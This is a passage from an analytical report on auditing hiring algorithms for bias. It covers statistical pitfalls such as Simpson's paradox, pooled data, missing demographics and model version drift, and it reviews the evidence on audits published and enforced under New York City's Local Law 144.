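The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, and estimates how much chance could have affected them. Barcelona's analysts shortlisted 3.51 per cent of non-binary candidates and 11.89 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.295. Only 285 records concerned non-binary candidates, so the lower rate represents about ten shortlistings. A rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.16 to 0.54, far below 0.8. This calculation treats every record as a separate person, but one person can appear in many records, so the true uncertainty is larger. Galdón-Clavell sensibly calls the finding indicative. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a recommendation to report uncertainty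 about a disparity's consequences as well as its existence. The retailer's auditor might be sure that the flag prevents some younger people from getting interviews, but much less sure how many of them would have got the job.

Next, the auditor breaks the results down by pay, working hours and age. In Barcelona's low-paid jobs, analysts shortlisted women and men at nearly the same rate. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, they shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs, 1.03 for part-time jobs and 0.77 among people aged 46 to 55. Women therefore did worst where the work was more secure or better paid. It is best to choose the breakdowns in advance, like the measure of fairness, because an auditor who tries enough of them will eventually find a bad result by chance.

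The auditor also needs to compare the results with what the organisation would do without the system. If the retailer switched off its flag, recruiters would read more applications themselves, and they might be more or less biased than the program. To find out, the auditor could have the program score applicants for a month without showing recruiters the scores, then compare its choices with theirs. The comparison should cover accuracy too, because a program that picks people at random will select every group at about the same rate. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for screening tools that look unbiased because they are bad at the task. The Barcelona audit had no such comparison, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate the platform's influence from the analysts'.

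Finally, the auditor repeats the measurement. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, but the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 to 9 per cent. Halving everyone's chances would halve the gap without making shortlisting fairer. The impact ratio, which is women's rate divided by men's, is a better guide here. These figures imply that it rose from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9, so women's relative chances improved. Nobody knows why they improved or whether the improvement lasted.

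Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers should monitor such figures continuously. This advice is sound, although an audit firm could profit from it. The EU AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but much of the data on who gets shortlisted belongs to the organisations that use those systems.

### A tool that passes overall and fails in both jobs

Breaking results down by job can reverse them. Suppose the retailer uses its scoring program for two jobs, and an auditor counts how many white and Black applicants the program selects.

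| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job Y | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 134 of 400 (33.5%) | 1.12 |

In each job, the program selects Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the white rate. When the auditor combines the jobs, Black applicants have the higher selection rate. The lowest impact ratio is then the one for white applicants, 30 divided by 33.5, or 0.90, so the program passes.

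The totals mislead because most Black applicants applied for Job X, where the program selects 45 per cent of all applicants, and most white applicants applied for Job Y, where it selects 18.5 per cent. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The auditor can remove the effect by giving the two jobs equal weight in both groups. The average selection rate is then 40 per cent for white applicants and 27 per cent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.675.

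The evidence is much stronger for Job X than for Job Y. A standard test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error, and auditors usually treat a result of 1.96 or more as statistically significant. The result is 3.5 for Job X and 1.3 for Job Y. With the same rates, Job Y would need about 860 applicants instead of 400 to reach 1.96. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule together with this test would flag only Job X, but should report Job Y as uncertain rather than pass it.

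Results for each job can also hide who gets considered for which job. In Barcelona, the agency matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492 and men to vacancies with an average of €17,639. Women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Even if every shortlist had been balanced, women would still have been competing for jobs that paid less on average. An auditor therefore needs the results for each job and a separate count of how people reach those jobs.

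### Four million applications through one vendor

Pooled figures have hidden disparities on a large scale. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor whose customers ask applicants to play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each customer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers use the results in different ways, but an applicant without a recommendation is unlikely to advance.

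The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates is 90 per cent of the highest, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny.

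Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and flagged a position only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. With hundreds of positions remaining, some would be flagged by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent. This cut the number flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82.

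| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Additional recommendations at equal rates | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row estimates how many more applications the models would have recommended if they had recommended every group at the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group. For Black applicants this is about 29 more per 100 applications to those positions, and for Asian applicants about 25. Nobody knows how many of these recommendations would have led to interviews or jobs. Grouping positions by occupation again hid most of the problem, because only architecture and engineering had pooled ratios below 0.8.

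The disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before launch. A company-funded outside study had found that developers constrained the seven models it inspected to avoid adverse impact during training. A possible explanation is that applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the test data. If so, no test before launch can replace measurement afterwards.

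Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they could not say whether an employer could justify a disparity or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well. Their data come from one vendor, whose games differ from ordinary CV screening. They also cannot show that the models were worse than human recruiters. They cite an experiment with fictitious CVs that found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions, but that experiment compared equally qualified applicants and their study did not, so its 7 per cent and their 10.6 per cent measure different things.

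The researchers also found that 4 per cent of people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, a harm that no employer could find in its own records. If each model rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, only about 0.02 per cent would be rejected all ten times. The vendor's models often agree, partly because they reuse an applicant's game results for 330 days. In the experiment with fictitious CVs, which covered 108 large companies, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. When the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, no applicant was unsuitable for every position, and each got at least 52 recommendations.

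Reporting results by position would remedy pooling, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend it to regulators and auditors. New York's bias audit rules allow auditors to combine several employers and jobs. Reporting by position requires the vendor to reveal more about its customers, and individuals are easier to identify in smaller groups. Bommasani and colleagues worked under a non-disclosure agreement that protected company information but did not let pymetrics edit or block their findings. Their access ended in December 2025. They worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and want legislators to consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

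Even a result for one position does not show which applicants lost out. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes changing each applicant's protected characteristics, and details closely linked to them, to the values of the favoured group. The auditor then scores the application again and checks whether the decision changes. In a test on census data, reviewing 5 per cent of decisions found 55 per cent of the people whom the method defines as harmed, compared with 6 per cent for a review that picked people by group membership. The test favours the method, because Barach used the same kind of change in the decision both to find harmed people and to define them. The test also used no hiring data, and the method misses any linked detail that the auditor forgets to change. It could still help the retailer decide which rejections to look at again,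 provided the vendor lets an outsider run applications through the program many times.

### What restricted and anonymised data do to the result

Vendors and deployers often give auditors only part of the data, sometimes for good privacy reasons. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained models on two public American datasets, covering whether people released from prison in Georgia reoffended and who had public health insurance in New York State. They measured racial disparities with good data, then made the data worse in various ways and repeated the audit many times.

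Small samples caused serious errors in simulated audits. In one case, the true difference between the groups was seven percentage points, but more than 10 per cent of audits with 1,000 people identified the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25 per cent of audits with 500 people. A large disparity could also look small or disappear if an auditor ran records through a model with one important detail missing. An auditor who doesn't know which details the model uses may never notice that one is missing. Auditors were very unlikely to misread the result when they had large samples with complete records and the model's real outputs.

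Synthetic data did worst. A program generates these artificial records to imitate the patterns in real ones, so that an auditor can study them without seeing anyone's personal details. One well-known generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which treatment looked equal whether the true disparity was small or large. The other three generators preserved some of the disparity but understated it. A retailer that gave its auditor synthetic applicant records could sincerely believe it was being open while removing evidence of the disparity the auditor was looking for.

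Zaccour and colleagues found a much better way to protect privacy when the auditor needs only basic rates. The organisation counts the correct and incorrect decisions for each group, adds a small random number to each count and gives the auditor the table. With this technique, called differential privacy, nobody can tell from the table whether a particular person was in the data. The organisation controls this noise with a setting called epsilon, and a lower epsilon means more noise and more privacy. An epsilon of 0.5 was very unlikely to lead auditors to the wrong conclusion with 1,000 people, and even 0.05 gave reliable results with more than 5,000.

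The noise matters more once the auditor breaks the results down into smaller groups. At an epsilon of 0.5, it changes each count by about two on average. For Job X, changing the count of 120 selected Black applicants by two would barely move the ratio of 0.67. For Job Y, the same change could turn a count of 14 selected applicants into 12 or 16, which would move the ratio to 0.60 or 0.80. An organisation that wants to protect privacy and report on small groups has to accept wider uncertainty or combine several months of data.

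A table of counts also limits what the auditor can examine. If the retailer supplies counts by age, the auditor cannot later look at young women separately or find out which details lowered their scores. Even so, in 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to investigate the tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Zaccour and colleagues suggest that organisations publish noisy tables by default and give auditors individual records under stricter safeguards. Sharing individual records is harder, because somebody has to vet the auditors, provide a secure place to work and accept some risk of a leak.

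### Equal base rates and biased records

Good access to records does not help much if the records reflect discrimination. A common way to make a hiring program fairer is to adjust its training data until employers appear to have called back the same share of each group. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) showed how this can appear to work while leaving a disparity in place.

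In one experiment, researchers sent 40,208 fictitious CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The CVs described applicants of different ages with comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19 per cent of those around 30 and 14 per cent of those around 50 or 65. Because the applicants were otherwise comparable, the researchers could attribute the difference to age. Ordinary hiring records do not allow this, since applicants in one group may be better qualified.

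Sariola and colleagues randomly deleted older applicants who had no callback until both age groups had the same callback rate, then trained programs to imitate the employers. They measured how often each program recommended people who should not have got a callback. Judged against the employers' actual decisions, one program seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points. When the researchers corrected the test records for discrimination, the same program favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. A neural network, a more flexible kind of model, favoured them by 9.5 points, the disparity given as about 10 per cent in the paper's summary.

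An invented example in the paper shows how the same decisions can look so different. Employers turned down 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and a program recommended 30 of the younger and 20 of the older. Judged against the employers' decisions, these are all mistakes, and the error rates are ten points apart. But another 20 younger people got callbacks only because they were young, and the program recommended 15 of them. Correcting the records adds those 15 to its mistakes, making 45 out of 120, or 37.5 per cent. Among the older applicants, 20 were turned down only because of their age, and the program had recommended 15 of them. Those 15 recommendations now count as correct, which leaves 5 mistakes out of 80, or 6.25 per cent. The gap grows to about 31 points, although the program's decisions are the same.

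Sariola and colleagues corrected real records by estimating how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age, then reversing the decisions that age seemed to have influenced most until the callback rates were equal. When they corrected both the training and test data, the first program's disparity fell from 4.2 to 1.7 points, and its accuracy score fell by about one point. This is promising, but they measured the improvement against test records corrected with the same method. If the method reversed the wrong decisions, the test records would contain the same errors, and there is no correct answer to check them against because nobody knows which fictitious applicants deserved a callback.

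The repair also requires an experiment, because the retailer cannot just assume that its younger and older applicants are equally qualified and alter its records until their results match. It could let researchers send matched fictitious applications through its own process. This exposes no real applicant's data, but it wastes recruiters' time and requires the researchers to deceive them. Most employers could not run a programme on the scale of the American experiment, so a regulator or a university would probably have to do it.

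### Results that expire

An accurate result can also go out of date, because the company that runs the language model inside a vendor's product can change or withdraw that model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how this affects an audit. The models read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university to suggest a different gender, origin or level of prestige. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

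Of the four models tested in 2025, two had retired by the following September and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. In the original test, it gave founders from elite universities more money than other founders, by 0.47 standard deviations. A year later, with the same prompts, that difference was 0.37, and an advantage for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to about zero.

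The nine effects Facchini measured changed significantly when taken together, but no single change remained significant under the strictest test, which accounted for differences between individual names and the number of comparisons. Another run five weeks later gave almost the same advantage for elite universities, 0.38, so random variation between runs probably does not explain all of the changes. However, the figure for an Anthropic model rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, and with only one repeat Facchini could not tell whether this was a real change or noise. The study is good evidence that a year-old audit may no longer describe the model in use, but it does not show how many months a result will last. An advantage for elite universities may have an economic justification, and Facchini does not claim that it is unfair.

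Replacing a model can move a bias to an outcome the original audit did not measure. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities about €30,400 more than the others. With its 2026 successor, that gap fell to €9,400, but the gap in the share of founders who received any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the first measurement would have reported a large improvement.

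The companies that run the models decide how much warning customers get. Facchini found that they promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could check whether a promise was kept, OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months and gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one of its models to a newer one. It announced this in a list of changes on its website, but a customer who saw only the model's answers would not have known.

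Facchini recommends using a fixed version where the company offers one, recording which model produced each answer, and treating any announced change as a reason for a new audit. These steps take the retailer little effort, but they depend on the model's owner supplying the information and the vendor passing it on. GPT-4.1 was a fixed version, so using one does not solve everything. Testing several models from the same company could show which biases persist from one version to the next, but would require more tests. The retailer could also choose a vendor that runs a downloadable model on its own computers. The model would then change only when the vendor decided to change it, but the vendor would have to maintain it.

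Between full audits, the retailer could run the same set of fictitious applications through every new version of the system and compare the results by age. This would catch a sudden change within a day. Old applications from real people would also work, but the retailer would have to keep their personal details long after the jobs were filled. The auditor would still need recent records to see whether the real applicants had changed.

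## What mandatory bias audits in New York City have shown

Pymetrics opened its records to researchers by choice, but in July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software and make employers publish the results. Researchers have since collected more than a hundred of these audits, and New York State has audited the agency that enforces the law.

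### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website before it uses the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer rarely has to provide one. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation.

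The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the calculations in a 2023 rule. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. If it scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

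The law requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied. Auditors don't have to examine age, disability or pregnancy. If the retailer used its flag for early leavers in New York, the auditor would have to compare men with women and white applicants with Black applicants, but not younger applicants with older ones. The law also doesn't require error rates for any group.

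It is also unclear how much of the hiring process the audit should cover. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor could examine the tool alone, part of the process around it or the whole process.

### How employers decide whether they are covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under DCWP's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

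Suppose the retailer's recruiters weight the program's score at 40 per cent, and work history and a cover letter at 30 per cent each. The law applies because the score carries the most weight. If the retailer changes the weights to a third each, the law no longer applies, even though the same program still scores the same people and the final ranking may barely change. The retailer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

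In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues traced the origins of the definition by analysing public comments on the draft rules. According to Gerchick and colleagues, they showed how industry lobbying had shaped both the definition and the focus on race and sex. DCWP's own account is consistent with this, but suggests there was also pressure to broaden the definition. After comments on its first draft, the agency changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", and after the next round it expanded the range of techniques that count as machine learning or AI.

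Groves and colleagues also interviewed auditors, who had trouble getting the data they needed, partly because the law binds employers but not vendors. The auditors feared that the law's vagueness would let bad actors pick favourable figures.

### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for bias audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent). Eleven employers had published both. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not apply to warehouses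 or restaurants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit they don't want to make public. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate what share these are of all employers covered by the law.

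Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

There is good reason to suspect that unfavourable audits are missing from the published reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors were speaking from memory and gave no counts, but the published ratios cannot refute their accounts because employers choose what to publish. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students started looking,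 though it may have stopped using the tool.

An employer's lawyer could sensibly advise against publishing audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The maximum may be higher for large employers, since the law also treats a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation. But an employer is unlikely to be fined if nobody can tell that it owes an audit.

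### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, most of them for a particular tool and position. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors and 11 auditors. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published a report. Over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software scores or ranks people, so the gap between the two figures overstates how many audits are missing. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that has criticised the law's audits. The team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

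In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with only nine of the 386 ratios being low, because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

Audits cover many groups, and a small one can easily have a low ratio by chance, so the 53 per cent does not mean that half the tools discriminate. In DCWP's example of an audit, the imaginary tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, but one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This prevents false alarms but also leaves those groups with no information. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, employers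 omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

Gerchick and colleagues separated each audit's results into sets by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. They found a ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, in 23 per cent of these sets, but never in results by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets with a low ratio, the tool had favoured white applicants over another group by enough to fall below that threshold. The other sets with a low ratio had no clear pattern.

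Many audits also lacked basic information. Some 86 per cent did not give the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and 62 per cent did not identify the job. Without the job, readers cannot tell whether pooling positions hides a disparity.

Some publishers nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI reported that a matching tool from the vendor Eightfold had "passed" several audit standards, although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI reported a failure. This may reflect its clients' choices more than its own, since clients have little reason to post a failed audit. Lam and colleagues, who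 have ties to BABL AI, wrote that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Test data, pooled data and the median

An auditor is supposed to use historical data, which are records of how the tool assessed real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. They could not identify the type in the other 9 per cent.

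Some audits used test data that was useless for judging the tool. In at least one, the auditor invented applicants and gave them random scores. With enough invented applicants, random scores produce impact ratios close to 1, however the tool treats real people. Another audit used test data that produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Historical data can mislead too, because a vendor may combine the records of several employers. An employer can then post the combined audit if it contributed its own records or had none to contribute. Suppose nine other employers use the retailer's program, and together they select 360 of 900 white applicants and 360 of 900 Black applicants. The retailer selects 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. The combined selection rates are 40 and 38 per cent, so the retailer can publish a ratio of 0.95.

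Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include some of the same results. The rule permits this, but applicants cannot use shared figures to see how these companies differ.

A further weakness of audits of scoring tools is that they compare how often each group scores above the median, although few employers interview everyone who does. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the retailer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15 and 5 per cent and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores, which would expose a gap like this one.

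### What missing applicants could hide

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than with complete data. The auditor has to report the number of applicants with missing data but leaves them out of the impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the excluded applicants could change the results.

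Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group nobody knows. If all of them belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives the range for the impact ratio.

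DCWP's example audit shows how much missing demographic data could affect an impact ratio. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 26.6 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.51. If they were all Black and the tool selected them all, the rate would be 420 / 640, or 65.6 per cent, and the ratio would be 1.27.

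A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. About 38 of the 250 would then be Black. The table gives the range of possible ratios under both assumptions.

| Group | Reported ratio | If all 250 belong to the group | If the 250 resemble the known applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| Black applicants | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
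| Native American or Alaska Native applicants | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

The impact ratio for women stays above 0.8 even in the worst case because the data already include 1,181 women. The reported ratio for the 41 Native American and Alaska Native applicants means very little unless someone knows who the missing people are.

Across the real audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70 per cent of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28 per cent. Neither percentage estimates how many ratios are below 0.8, because both allow for the unlikely case that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. The missing people are also unlikely to all belong to one group, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. But people who decline to state their race may well differ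 from those who state it, so the second assumption could be wrong too.

Auditors could narrow these ranges with little extra work, because the tool's records include how many of the unknown applicants it selected. If it rejected 130 of the 250 unknown applicants in the example, the lowest possible selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 520, and the ratio would be 0.63 instead of 0.51, with the white rate unchanged. The city requires audits to report only the total number of unknown applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend also requiring the selection rates for these applicants.

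### Enforcement before and after 2026

DCWP was not well prepared to check any of this. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that there had been few complaints and promised to continue with an "education-first approach".

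A small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. Applicants may not know that a tool rejected them, and those who do know may not get through to DCWP. In December 2025, the state comptroller's office published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Its staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing.

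DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The true number of violations is probably much higher, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review would have missed any employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

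Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits, including the HireVue audits with shared results, and would gain from stricter enforcement. But their account of the 32 companies matches DLA Piper's, and they include the city's response. DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complainants, better reviews of audits and more use of outside expertise.

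DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's office concluded that it did. A better complaints process will help applicants who suspect a violation, but most applicants cannot know how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

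The agency changed direction in 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner after Mayor Zohran Mamdani's election, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. DCWP now has a better chance of finding employers that publish nothing, but its larger budget and WilmerHale's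 warning do not show that it has penalised anyone over a bias audit.

### Whether the law changed hiring

Because the law requires an audit every year, comparing successive audits should show whether impact ratios are improving. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. The organisations behind the other 12 may have stopped using the tool, stopped complying or posted the new report somewhere hard to find.

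Even the 13 pairs of reports provide little evidence of whether outcomes changed. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, so they would show no improvement even if hiring had become much fairer. Others combined old and new data. The reports also lacked version numbers, so readers could not tell whether a vendor had altered the tool between audits. Some organisations replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and the earlier figures would have been lost if researchers had not saved copies.

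To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to compare hiring in New York with hiring in similar places, before and after July 2023. A vendor with customers inside and outside the city could supply the records. The pymetrics data ends in December 2022, about half a year too early. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues attempted this comparison. Published audits alone would not be enough for it, because they contain no figures from before the law or from employers outside its scope.

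The closest evidence of an effect is that a few employers say they have stopped using these tools in New York. As Wright and colleagues point out, using fewer tools must mean less bias from tools. But applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the software treat them more fairly than it did, and the law does not require employers to publish figures on recruiters' decisions.

### Judging the law by what it reveals

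Defenders of Local Law 144 can argue that a fairer test is how much useful information it brings out, because it requires only disclosure and does not forbid unfair outcomes. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticisms, have some sympathy with this view. They argue that such laws build companies' capacity to comply and help outsiders challenge what companies do. They expect the law to work mainly by making employers pause, measure outcomes and discuss whether they need the tools at all. This resembles the deliberation argument for ethics-based auditing, and their evidence for it is the employers who said they had stopped using the tools.

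Researchers have learned a lot about auditing from the law. Without it, outsiders would probably not know how often auditors lack demographic data, or that one auditor used random numbers. But researchers have not learned from it how many employers in the city use hiring tools or how fair a typical tool is. If employers with bad results keep them private, the published audits make the tools look fairer than they are. The disparities at pymetrics's customers became known because the vendor shared its records.

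Applicants have gained less than researchers. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found nothing. None of the reports they found explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. A Black applicant who reads that the ratio for Black candidates is 0.84 also needs to know how recruiters would have treated the same people without the tool, since the alternative could be worse.

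The law therefore works poorly even as a disclosure law, but the city could fix much of this without setting a pass mark for audits. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer gives it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and want the agency to publish all audits in one place. With both changes, an employer could no longer escape the law by changing how much weight it gives a score, and anyone who knew it used such a tool could check the register for an audit. Some employers would still hide their tools, but if the agency discovered one, it could treat the missing entry as a violation.

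Weaker federal enforcement could lead New York employers to publish more unfavourable audits while giving them less reason to act on the results. If the EEOC rescinds its guidelines as planned, employers will still have to publish impact ratios, because the city's rule contains its own formula. They may be less afraid to publish a low ratio, although applicants could still sue. But according to Wright and colleagues, the law relied partly on the risk of EEOC enforcement to push employers towards fairer tools.

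## What happened to measured fairness after audits

Few of New York's published audits allow a fair comparison of the same tool at two dates. In a handful of cases elsewhere, somebody measured a disparity before and after an audit, or came close to doing so. A smaller disparity after an audit does not prove that the audit worked, because disparities also change without one.

Measured fairness can change without an audit, as it did among recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports the gender balance of the candidates they viewed, clicked on and contacted each month. When recruiters ignored the software's suggestions and searched for themselves, the balance kept shifting, plausibly because they had less time for each job in busy periods. In the last two months of the data, the candidates they contacted were almost perfectly balanced. If an audit had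 taken place shortly before, this balance could have been mistaken for its effect.

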